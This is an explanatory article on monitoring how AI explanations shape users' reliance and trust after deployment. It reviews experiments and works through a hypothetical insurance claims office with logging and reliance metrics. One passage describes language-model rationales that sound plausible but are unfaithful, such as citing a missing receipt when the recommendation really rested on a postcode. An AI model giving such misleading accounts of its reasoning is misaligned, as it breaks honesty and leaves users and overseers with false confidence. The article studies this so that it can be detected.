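# Monitoring how AI explanations affect users' decisions, and how trust in a deployed system changes over time

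## What is measured, and why tests before launch are not enough

Many AI systems that help people make decisions also explain their recommendations. A fraud model may give an analyst a risk score along with the payment details that raised it, and a coding assistant may list the steps it will take before it takes them. Designers add such explanations so that users will catch the system's mistakes and accept its good advice. An organisation finds out whether users do so by monitoring, which means collecting evidence during daily use on how the explanations affect decisions and how trust in the system changes over time.

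Users of a deployed system may say they like its explanations, but that is little evidence that the explanations help. Better decisions since the launch are also weak evidence, because the recommendations alone could have caused the improvement. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out this problem in an earlier study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists looked for the risk of low blood oxygen in records of past operations. The doctors did better with a model that explained its warnings than with their own knowledge alone, but they were never given the model without the explanations, so the study offers no evidence on what the explanations added. An office that introduces a tool and its explanations on the same day can't separate their effects either.

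### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by asking users. Reliance is what the user does, which for a decision aid means following a recommendation or not. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery. It treats trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all stop people from acting on that attitude. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions the opposite case, a user who doubts the system but has to rely on it anyway.

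In experiments, people's trust in a tool does not always match how accurately they judge its output or how willing they are to rely on it. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's trust in classical planning software and in planning software built on a language model. The language model's written explanations made participants more accurate when they evaluated plans, but barely changed their trust. An owner who had surveyed only trust would have concluded that the explanations had almost no effect. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, 2024) followed 51 gig drivers as they used a tool that recommended work schedules. Hedged wording and more finely divided predictions made the drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little. Because the drivers reported this willingness themselves, the study does not show what they would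 do on a given shift.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the usual names to two ways reliance on automation can go wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

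Over-reliance and under-reliance can both be counted when a system gives one recommendation per case. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that users follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. A user who follows right recommendations more often than wrong ones shows discrimination, the ability to tell them apart. Good results do not prove that a user has this ability because, as Raees and Papangelis observe, someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well while merely complying.

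Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that a match on average is not enough, because trust should also follow differences in what the system can do across functions and situations. For example, an insurance clerk might trust a tool about the right amount overall, but too much on flood damage and too little on broken windscreens.

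### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, for monitoring purposes, is anything that the user sees as a reason for a recommendation. Most deployed systems use one or more of these forms:

- Factors: a fraud analyst's review screen lists the features of a transaction that raised or lowered its risk score.
- Heatmap: colour over a chest X-ray marks the region that weighed most in the model's reading.
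- Cited sources: a search assistant links each statement in its answer to a web page.
- Written rationale: a planning tool adds a paragraph on why its proposed route meets the delivery deadline.
- Plan: a coding agent lists the files it will edit and the commands it will run, then waits for approval.

A confidence score is a borderline case of an explanation, because it indicates how far to believe the recommendation without giving a reason for it. But it often appears in the same panel as the explanation and can affect reliance by itself. An owner who adds a score and a list of factors at the same time will have trouble telling later which one affected reliance. Forms of explanation also differ in the records they leave, since clicking a link to a source leaves a record but reading a list of factors that is always on the screen does not.

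### What a test before launch misses

A team can test explanations before launch by giving people cases with known answers and choosing which screen each person sees. Both are advantages over live use. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call evaluations before deployment valuable but inherently limited. For explanations, the limits come from the users, the system and its cases, and the conditions of the test.

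Users change as they gain experience with a tool. Everyone in a launch test is new to it, but a year later hardly any users will be. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time, although they recognised its imperfections. Behaviour can also change. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

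*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants who had used AI before were especially sceptical and reluctant to change their minds, while newcomers to AI often gave up a correct answer for a misleading suggestion. Because this result compares different people, it cannot show how any one person would change with experience. It does suggest that tests with new users are a poor guide to how experienced staff will respond. Research offers little help in predicting how a user will change, because most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured reliance one interaction at a time and left its development over time largely unexplored.

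The system and its cases change too. When a supplier releases a new model, both the recommendations and the reasons change for users who learned their habits on the old one. A storm can bring in a type of insurance claim that was rare in the test set. Rao and colleagues note that even without an update, many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. These changes get mixed up with changes in the users. For example, Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in three months, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady improvement of the product all likely contributed.

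Finally, test subjects seldom face the stakes or workload of the job. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about seven simulated the AI instead of building one. A crowd worker loses very little by accepting a bad recommendation, whereas a fraud analyst is accountable for both speed and correctness, and an error costs the merchant money.

A pair of studies with professional fraud analysts shows most clearly how much the conditions of a test matter. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues asked three analysts to accept or decline online payments, half of which were fraudulent, and attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues later worked with the same merchant and analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen. They restored the true fraud rate of 15%,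 let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague as they would at work, and scored decisions by the revenue lost to mistakes. They also included random or irrelevant explanations for comparison. They found no evidence that the real explanations improved decisions.

Three analysts is a small sample, and the second study changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change removed the benefit. But the people, the merchant and the explanation methods stayed the same, so the design of the test is the most likely source of the difference. A team can test with its own staff, on its own cases, at the normal pace of work, which solves much of the problem of stakes and workload. But the team still won't learn how staff will use the tool after a year of experience, or how they will handle next year's cases.

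### What practitioners say they lack

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST numbers AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, is the broadest account so far of what organisations find hard about monitoring AI after launch. Its authors worked at the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal staff at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 members of a NIST consortium at the largest, and they reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. Six categories of monitoring came out of this work:

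| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including transparency and quality |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
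| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on human well-being |

Explanations and trust fall mainly under human factors, a category that took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature. Rao and colleagues read the difference as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. They also list a lack of research on feedback loops, in which people's use of a system and the system's behaviour affect each other. For example, if a claims tool learned from handlers' past decisions, handlers who accepted its errors would reinforce them.

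The other gaps concern what an organisation can learn about its users. Usage logs record what people did, but not what they intended or perceived. Participants also thought that organisations make too little use of telemetry, the data that software records automatically as people work with it. One participant expected users to ignore automated pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to answer. If only unhappy users answered, the system's owner would underestimate trust. To follow both trust and reliance, an owner therefore needs to combine the logs, which cover every user, with a survey that satisfied users also answer.

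One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", which they explained as "how users change behavior based on using these systems". The report records this as a gap and offers no method for closing it. Its evidence consists of near-verbatim notes of what anonymous practitioners said and excerpts from papers. This evidence is a good guide to which problems practitioners notice, but it gives no estimate of how common or harmful interpretive drift is. An organisation that wants to know has to measure it in its own records.

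### A claims office

A hypothetical insurance office illustrates how such measurement works. Forty claims handlers decide whether to pay each claim or refer it for investigation. An AI tool recommends "pay" or "refer" for each claim, and a panel beside the recommendation shows three reasons, such as a recent change to the policy, a repair bill above the usual range and a missing receipt. The tool is right 85% of the time, and handlers can override it.

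Each month auditors take 1,000 claims at random and work out the correct answer for each, which gives the office its ground truth. In an average month the tool is right on 850 of them and wrong on 150. A handler who accepted every recommendation unread would therefore decide 85% of claims correctly, but would also follow every wrong recommendation. Agreement rates alone would not show the office that the handler was following wrong recommendations. Many organisations have no such audit, and Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or missing.

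A month's audit of 1,000 claims, spread evenly, covers 25 per handler, and fewer than four of those carry a wrong recommendation. The audit can therefore show something about the office as a whole, but very little about whether a particular handler relies on the tool too much.

The office should choose its measures first and start recording them early, because it cannot collect a baseline later. It needs to measure reliance from the decision records, the time handlers spend on each claim, and trust through a short questionnaire. It then has to separate the effects of the panel of reasons from changes that would have happened anyway as handlers gained experience and the mix of claims shifted. A correct decision does not prove that anyone looked at the reasons, so the office also needs to test attention, for instance with planted errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations with known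 answers. The results can help it interpret changes such as a fall in review time, which might come from carelessness or from skill. After that, it can decide whether to alter the panel, the training or the workload, and check what the law requires.

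## How explanations change decisions: what experiments have found

The panel of reasons at the claims office could affect handlers in at least four ways, and each would produce a different pattern in the audited claims. Researchers have found signs of all four, sometimes in experiments that look similar. The dominant effect seems to depend largely on how easily users can check the reasons against the case.

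### Four possible effects

Designers hope that giving reasons will make recommendations quicker to check. A handler who reads "missing receipt" can look for the receipt in the file instead of going through the whole claim. If the receipt is there, the handler has probably caught an error. Handlers should then follow fewer wrong recommendations, and follow right ones at least as often as before, because their checks will tend to confirm the right ones.

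Reasons can also persuade handlers without helping them judge whether a recommendation is right. Three plausible factors make even a wrong recommendation look well founded, so handlers follow more recommendations, both right and wrong.

A busy handler may skip the panel, because reading it takes effort and the handler can accept the recommendation without doing so. In that case, the panel changes neither rate.

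Finally, explanations give users reasons they can dispute. A handler who learns that the tool flagged a claim for its high repair bill may remember that this garage is always expensive, and pay the claim. That helps when the handler's objection is sound. But a handler who can find an objection to almost any reason will follow both right and wrong recommendations less often.

Of these effects, only making recommendations easier to check should reliably help handlers tell good advice from bad. Persuasion can still improve the office's results, because the tool is usually right. In a month's audit, the tool made 850 right recommendations and 150 wrong ones. If the panel made handlers follow 4 percentage points more of each, they would make 34 more correct decisions and 6 more mistakes from following wrong advice. Accuracy would rise by 2.8 percentage points, even though handlers would be no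 better at telling good advice from bad.

### When checking is worth the effort

Early experiments gave little support to the designers' hope. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including sentiment analysis and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants could therefore do little to raise their scores just by accepting the AI's answers blindly. The explanations made them accept more of those answers, whether right or wrong.

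Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that such results came from a narrow range of tasks. In their account, a person who receives a recommendation can accept it, which takes almost no effort but risks a mistake, or engage with the task. Engaging means solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer, which takes effort but makes a correct answer more likely. People weigh effort against accuracy, often without noticing, so an explanation will reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking considerably easier. It may not do so in a reading comprehension test, where following the AI's argument can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

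Five experiments tested the account with 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error.

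The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, participants over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in small ones, as the account predicts for harder work. The highlighted path had no detectable effect on over-reliance in 10-by-10 mazes, which people could easily solve alone, or in 25-by-25 mazes. It reduced over-reliance in 50-by-50 mazes, which were laborious to solve alone.

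The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions described the same kind of path, but participants had to map each word onto the maze. In both medium and large mazes, they over-relied on the AI more than participants who saw the highlighted path. An unplanned analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. This fits the idea that people skip an explanation that takes too much effort to use.

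A small third experiment made the errors easy to see. On some screens the path stopped at the wall it would have crossed, and on others it turned blue beyond the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version followed a wrong suggestion. In the fourth experiment, participants over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

In the last experiment, participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation. The credits they were willing to give up showed how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more in roughly the conditions where explanations save effort.

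Mazes suit this account unusually well because users can tell whether the answer is right by checking whether the highlighted path reaches the exit or runs into a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many real explanations give only a rough idea of what influenced the model and do not show whether its answer is true. The claims panel contains both kinds of reason. A handler can settle whether a receipt is missing, but confirming that a repair bill is above the usual range does not establish whether the claim is honest.

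The experiment on pay suggests that an office that rewards handlers for speed discourages them from checking, whatever the panel shows. Forcing users to pause before they can accept a recommendation makes blind acceptance less convenient, so checking becomes relatively more attractive.

### Higher scores without better discrimination

More recent experiments report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, which shows where a gain in accuracy comes from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether an asking price was reasonable or too high. Each participant saw photographs and technical details for 16 cars, and a recommendation for each from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that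 the model was right on 75% of them. Half the participants also saw written rationales for the recommendations.

The rationales raised the share of correct decisions by about 2.9 percentage points, a gain that was statistically significant in the researchers' planned test. The gain came from cases in which the model was right. Participants followed 69.9% of right recommendations without rationales and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without rationales and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

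The higher score is not evidence that participants got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because most of the recommendations were right. Right recommendations made up three-quarters of the cases, so following 4.7 points more of them raised the overall score by about 3.5 points. Wrong ones made up a quarter, so overriding 2.3 points fewer of them lowered it by about 0.6 points. If participants had become 4.7 points more willing to follow every recommendation, right or wrong, the score would still have risen by more than 2 points. A participant who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored 75%, compared with 66.9% for the best of the experiment's four groups.

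Mishra and colleagues also tested whether the rationales affected participants' responses to right and wrong recommendations differently, and found no sign that they did. Each participant saw only about four wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Signal detection theory offers a formal way to make this comparison, because it separates a general readiness to say yes from the ability to tell cases apart.

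The experiment also tested a different kind of transparency by showing half the participants three recommendations from the model, one based on the photographs, one based on the technical details, and the overall one. The others saw only the overall recommendation. The extra detail made participants more compliant. They followed right recommendations 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% without it, and overrode wrong ones 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9%. Here the drop in overriding wrong recommendations was statistically significant.

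Showing participants the two partial assessments changed their decisions only when the assessments agreed. On those cars, participants overrode 25.0% of wrong recommendations when they saw the assessments and 37.5% when they didn't. The researchers had arranged for the model to be right on 75% of cars whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement didn't make a recommendation more likely to be right. Participants seem to have taken it as confirmation anyway, although both assessments came from the same model and could share the same mistakes. Showing claims handlers three reasons that all support the same decision could have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

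One explanation Mishra and colleagues suggest is that the rationales described how the model reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. They cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who could see how a model worked were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case. They also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, which found that AI assistance improved performance but that explanations did not improve it further. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations rarely do anything, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others.

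A different form of explanation produced more reliance in an experiment on house prices. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change for the model's answer to change. It usually gives a single example, such as a house 20 square metres smaller whose predicted price falls below a given threshold. An interval-based version gives a range, perhaps 15 to 30 square metres smaller. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 236 participants a single-example counterfactual, an interval-based one, a list of scores for how much each feature mattered, or no explanation.

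Participants first estimated house prices while seeing the AI's prediction. Those given interval explanations came closer to the true prices than those given no explanation. Later, participants could make each estimate themselves or leave it to the AI, and the interval group chose the AI significantly more often. The other two types of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often participants chose the AI. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, every group left most estimates to the AI, so the difference in how often they chose it disappeared.

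Röber and colleagues call choosing the AI "demonstrated trust", though it measures reliance. They did not report whether participants chose the AI more often when its prediction was good than when it was bad, so the explanations could have increased reliance by persuading participants as easily as by helping them understand the AI. The interval group was no better than the others at guessing what the AI would predict for a new house, which is some reason to doubt that intervals improved understanding. The explanation types also did not differ significantly from one another, so the evidence that intervals work better than the alternatives is weaker than the paper's term "superiority" suggests.

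### Experiments with people at work

The best evidence that explanations can help professionals catch errors comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked factory workers to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from pictures. Of these boards, 28 had defects. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the defect might be. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference in their performance came from the heatmaps or from chance.

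The 48 workers who completed the task properly had almost 14 years of experience on average. Those with heatmaps caught 93.0% of the defective boards, compared with 82.0% for those with only the score. The heatmap group also followed the AI more often when it was right (98.6% compared with 93.5%) and overruled it more often when it was wrong (96.9% compared with 86.4%). Both differences were statistically significant. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

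These results fit the idea that explanations help when they make the AI's answers easier to check. A heatmap shows the worker where to look, and a glance at the faultless board shows whether something is missing there. However, the AI's published accuracy implies only about five wrong answers in 200, so the finding on overruling rests on how workers handled about five particular pictures. The experiment also lasted at most 35 minutes, so it doesn't show whether workers would still examine the marked spots after a year.

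The same researchers ran a parallel experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and some also saw a heatmap. The heatmaps improved the radiologists' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the right scores but overruled fewer of the wrong ones, 50.8% compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that drop, so it may be chance, but the result gives no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

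The figures from the three tasks are easier to compare when all of them show how often people followed the advice:

| Task and explanation | Right recommendations followed, without → with explanation | Wrong recommendations followed, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices, written rationale | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Circuit boards, heatmap | 93.5% → 98.6% | 13.6% → 3.1% |
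| Chest X-rays, heatmap | 72.4% → 82.1% | 42.3% → 49.2% |

Overall accuracy improved in all three tasks, but people followed fewer wrong recommendations only in the circuit board task. A system owner who tracked only accuracy would have missed this difference.

Employees at the fashion company Tapestry were less willing to follow a model they could understand than one they could not. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, employees received a recommendation from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions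 and holidays (Brown, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*). Employees could see how the average worked but not how the machine learning model reached its answers.

Employees accepted the machine learning model's recommendations more often than the simple model's, and performed better with them. When the two models were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 people, including ten of the decision makers, to find out why. When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees made up a story about how its inputs had caused an error, and then overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the employees believed they understood a complex process better than they did.

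This is good evidence that employees can reason their way into rejecting sound advice, but it does not isolate the effect of an explanation, because the two models used different data and methods. Employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model. The researchers attribute that model's higher acceptance to this knowledge combined with the difficulty of questioning the model. At Siemens, by contrast, both groups received the same scores and only the heatmap varied.

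The tasks also differed in how far users could check an explanation. An inspector who sees a marked spot on a circuit board can check it immediately, because any defect is visible in the picture. A Tapestry employee who doubts a sales forecast has to wait to see whether customers buy the products. Knowing how the forecast was calculated gave the employee reasons to doubt it but no way to resolve the doubt. Chest X-rays fall in between, since a heatmap can direct a radiologist to a shadow, but the radiologist still has to judge whether the shadow is a lesion.

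Ease of checking fits all of these results better than users' expertise does, although comparing such different experiments cannot prove that it was the cause. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit board task with crowd workers who had no inspection experience, the heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. Radiologists had long experience and still did not catch more of the AI's errors. At Tapestry, employees rejected good advice because they were confident in their own understanding.

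The fraud analysts studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues gained no detectable benefit from real explanations, perhaps because the explanations didn't help them check the model's conclusion. An analyst could see which payment details raised the risk score but may have had no quick way to find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

Explanations may also affect some kinds of recommendation more than others. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where counsellors used a model to assess each newly registered job seeker's risk. Some counsellors also saw the six features that contributed most to the assessment. The paper argues that explanations can make people more confident about some options than about others, however accurate the model is. The claims office should therefore analyse "pay" and "refer" recommendations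 separately. If the panel made handlers more willing to refer claims and less willing to pay them, the two changes could cancel out in the overall rate at which handlers follow recommendations.

### Written rationales from language models

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's actual process, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them do what they are trying to do. A fluent rationale can be highly plausible but unfaithful, in which case it may give users unjustified confidence and hide how the model fails.

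Suppose the claims office replaced its panel with a written paragraph, which might say that the tool recommends "refer" because a receipt is missing, when the recommendation really depended on the customer's postcode. A handler who checked would find that the receipt was missing and accept the recommendation. Confirming that fact has some value, but the handler would not learn why the tool had singled out the claim, and would get the wrong idea of which claims the tool handles well. The office could not detect this failure from decision records, because a faithful rationale and an unfaithful one can lead to the same click. It would have to test the model itself, for example by changing the postcode and seeing whether the recommendation changed.

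Written rationales do not always increase reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. The system was right about half of them. For each verdict, participants decided whether to use it or call for more research, and they could open two documents it was based on. One group saw a rationale for the verdict, and another a rationale for how certain the system was. A control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

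The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the system's verdicts. The control group used 72.8% of right verdicts and 35.5% of wrong ones. Both figures were slightly higher in the group with a rationale for the verdict (76.1% and 39.5%), as in the used-car experiment, and slightly lower in the group with a rationale for uncertainty (71.4% and 32.1%), but differences this small could easily be chance.

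The rationales had a clearer effect on what people read. In the control group, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those given a rationale for the verdict and 55% of those given a rationale for its certainty. Many participants apparently used the rationale as a substitute for some of the evidence. Some also used it to find errors, especially when it did not match the documents. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the rationales more and the documents less, though these links were weak.

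In this experiment, reading less did not lead to a detectable increase in over-reliance. But the participants assessed only eight claims, the documents were on the same screen, and most participants still opened at least one document for each claim. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where checking the evidence required clicking through to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people did so. People may therefore check less than these participants did if their workplace makes the evidence harder to reach than the rationale.

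The written explanations in the planning experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues did improve accuracy, perhaps because a reader can compare each step of a plan with the goal. "Written rationale" is therefore too broad a category for monitoring. The system's owner should record whether each rationale points to something the user can check, and whether the user opened it.

### Predictions that a live monitor can test

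The claims office can test for these effects if it compares decisions made with the panel and decisions made without it on similar claims. Overall rates may not be enough, because several effects can operate at once. If the panel persuaded some handlers and provoked others to argue, the average might not move, and the office could conclude that everyone was skipping it. The experiments suggest where each effect should be strongest, which gives the office a second way to tell them apart:

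| Effect of the panel | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Where to look for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes checking cheaper | As often or more often | Less often | Laborious claims whose reasons the handler can verify in the file |
| Persuades | More often | More often | Claims for which all the reasons point the same way |
| Handlers skip it | No change | No change | Long or technical reasons, and busy days |
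| Gives grounds to argue | Less often | Less often, or no change | Surprising recommendations on claims that the handler cannot settle from the file |

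## Measuring reliance from decision records

The claims office needs to know how often handlers follow right recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones to find out whether the panel makes checking easier, persuades handlers or goes unread. It can estimate both rates from ordinary decision records if it stores a few items for every claim and later adds the correct answer for a random sample.

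### What to log for each decision

| Item | What the office cannot work out without it |
|---|---|
| The case: claim number, type, amount and a code for the handler | Whether reliance differs between kinds of claim, or only the mix of claims has changed |
| The recommendation as displayed, with the model version | Whether the handler followed it |
| The explanation as displayed, with its version | Whether a change in decisions coincided with a change in the panel |
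| Whether the handler opened the explanation | Whether it had no effect because nobody looked at it |
| The handler's first judgment, where the office asked for one | Whether the recommendation changed the handler's mind |
| The final decision, including "cannot tell" | Any measure of reliance |
| The times at which the recommendation appeared and the handler decided | How reliance changes with experience, and which decisions came before an update |
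| The correct answer, with its source and date | Whether the handler was right to follow the recommendation |

The office should save the recommendation and the reasons exactly as the handler saw them, because running the model again later may produce different ones. It also needs a shared claim number to join records from different systems. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring. Even a small office has this difficulty if the tool's supplier stores the recommendations and the office's software stores the decisions.

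The handler's judgment before seeing the tool's recommendation is the hardest item to obtain, because the recommendation normally appears as soon as the handler opens the claim. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers had participants decide once before seeing the advice and again after it. Several of the measures in those studies depend on that first decision, so an organisation cannot calculate them from its ordinary logs alone.

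### Agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance

Three rates need no first judgment:

- Agreement rate = recommendations followed ÷ all recommendations
- Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Agreement needs no ground truth either, so the office can calculate it every day for every claim. The other two rates depend on the monthly audit. These are the audit results for the first and sixth months after launch:

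| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 850) | 680 | 782 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 150) | 60 | 105 |
| Agreement rate | 74.0% | 88.7% |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 8% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 70% |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 770 (77.0%) | 827 (82.7%) |

A handler decides correctly by following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, so handlers made 680 + 90 = 770 correct decisions in month 1. In month 6, they followed 102 more right recommendations than in month 1 but also 45 more wrong ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points even though over-reliance went from 40% to 70%. In both months, handlers were less accurate than the tool alone. That doesn't justify removing them, because accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, however serious it is.

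The agreement rate rose too, but that alone doesn't mean the handlers made better decisions. They would also have reached 88.7% agreement by following all 850 right recommendations and 37 of the 150 wrong ones, and 96.3% of their decisions would then have been correct. If they had followed all 150 wrong recommendations and 737 of the 850 right ones, agreement would have been the same, but only 73.7% of their decisions would have been correct.

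The over-reliance rate is the most affected by chance because it is based on only 150 claims. Its margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so chance could easily produce a rise from 40% to 45%, but the rise from 40% to 70% is far too large to be explained that way.

### What the first judgment adds

A handler who follows a right recommendation may have been about to make the same decision anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the usual rates cannot separate influence from this kind of overlap. They therefore count only the cases in which the person's first judgment and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

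- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched from a wrong first judgment to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a right first judgment despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to switch would score 1 on both. Suppose the claims office had a first judgment for every audited claim, that asking for it changed nothing, and that handlers' first judgments were equally good in both months:

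| First judgment and recommendation | Claims each month | Followed in month 1 | Followed in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| First judgment wrong, recommendation right | 270 | 100 | 202 |
| First judgment right, recommendation wrong | 110 | 20 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 40 | 40 |

RAIR rises from 37% (100 of 270) to 75% (202 of 270), and RSR falls from 82% (90 of 110) to 41% (45 of 110). The table also shows that handlers followed 105 wrong recommendations in month 6. In 65 of these cases the handler gave up a right answer, and in the other 40 the handler would have made the same mistake without the tool.

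Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. RAIR was 38.9% with the highlighting and 29.6% without it, while RSR was 69.5% with it and 71.9% without it. They conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow more advice. The evidence is weak, because the gain in RAIR was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05) and an experiment of this size could have missed a modest loss in RSR.

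*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations produced a higher RAIR than feature-based ones, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the loss in RSR could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%. A team that published only RAIR would have reported the example-based explanations as a success.

The office should check which denominator each study used before comparing its own figures with published ones. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review defines over-reliance as the number of correct first judgments that people abandoned, divided by all initial disagreements. The office's month 6 decisions would give an over-reliance rate of 17% (65 of 380) by that definition, compared with 70% by the definition above.

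Some tools recommend a number instead of a choice. For these, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

- Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a handler first values a repair at £2,000, the tool suggests £3,000 and the handler settles on £2,400, the weight of advice is £400/£1,000, or 0.4. Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts this fraction. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because it ignores direction, a handler who moved away from the advice, to £1,600, would also score 0.4, so the office should flag such cases. Like the agreement rate, it doesn't show whether changing the estimate was wise.

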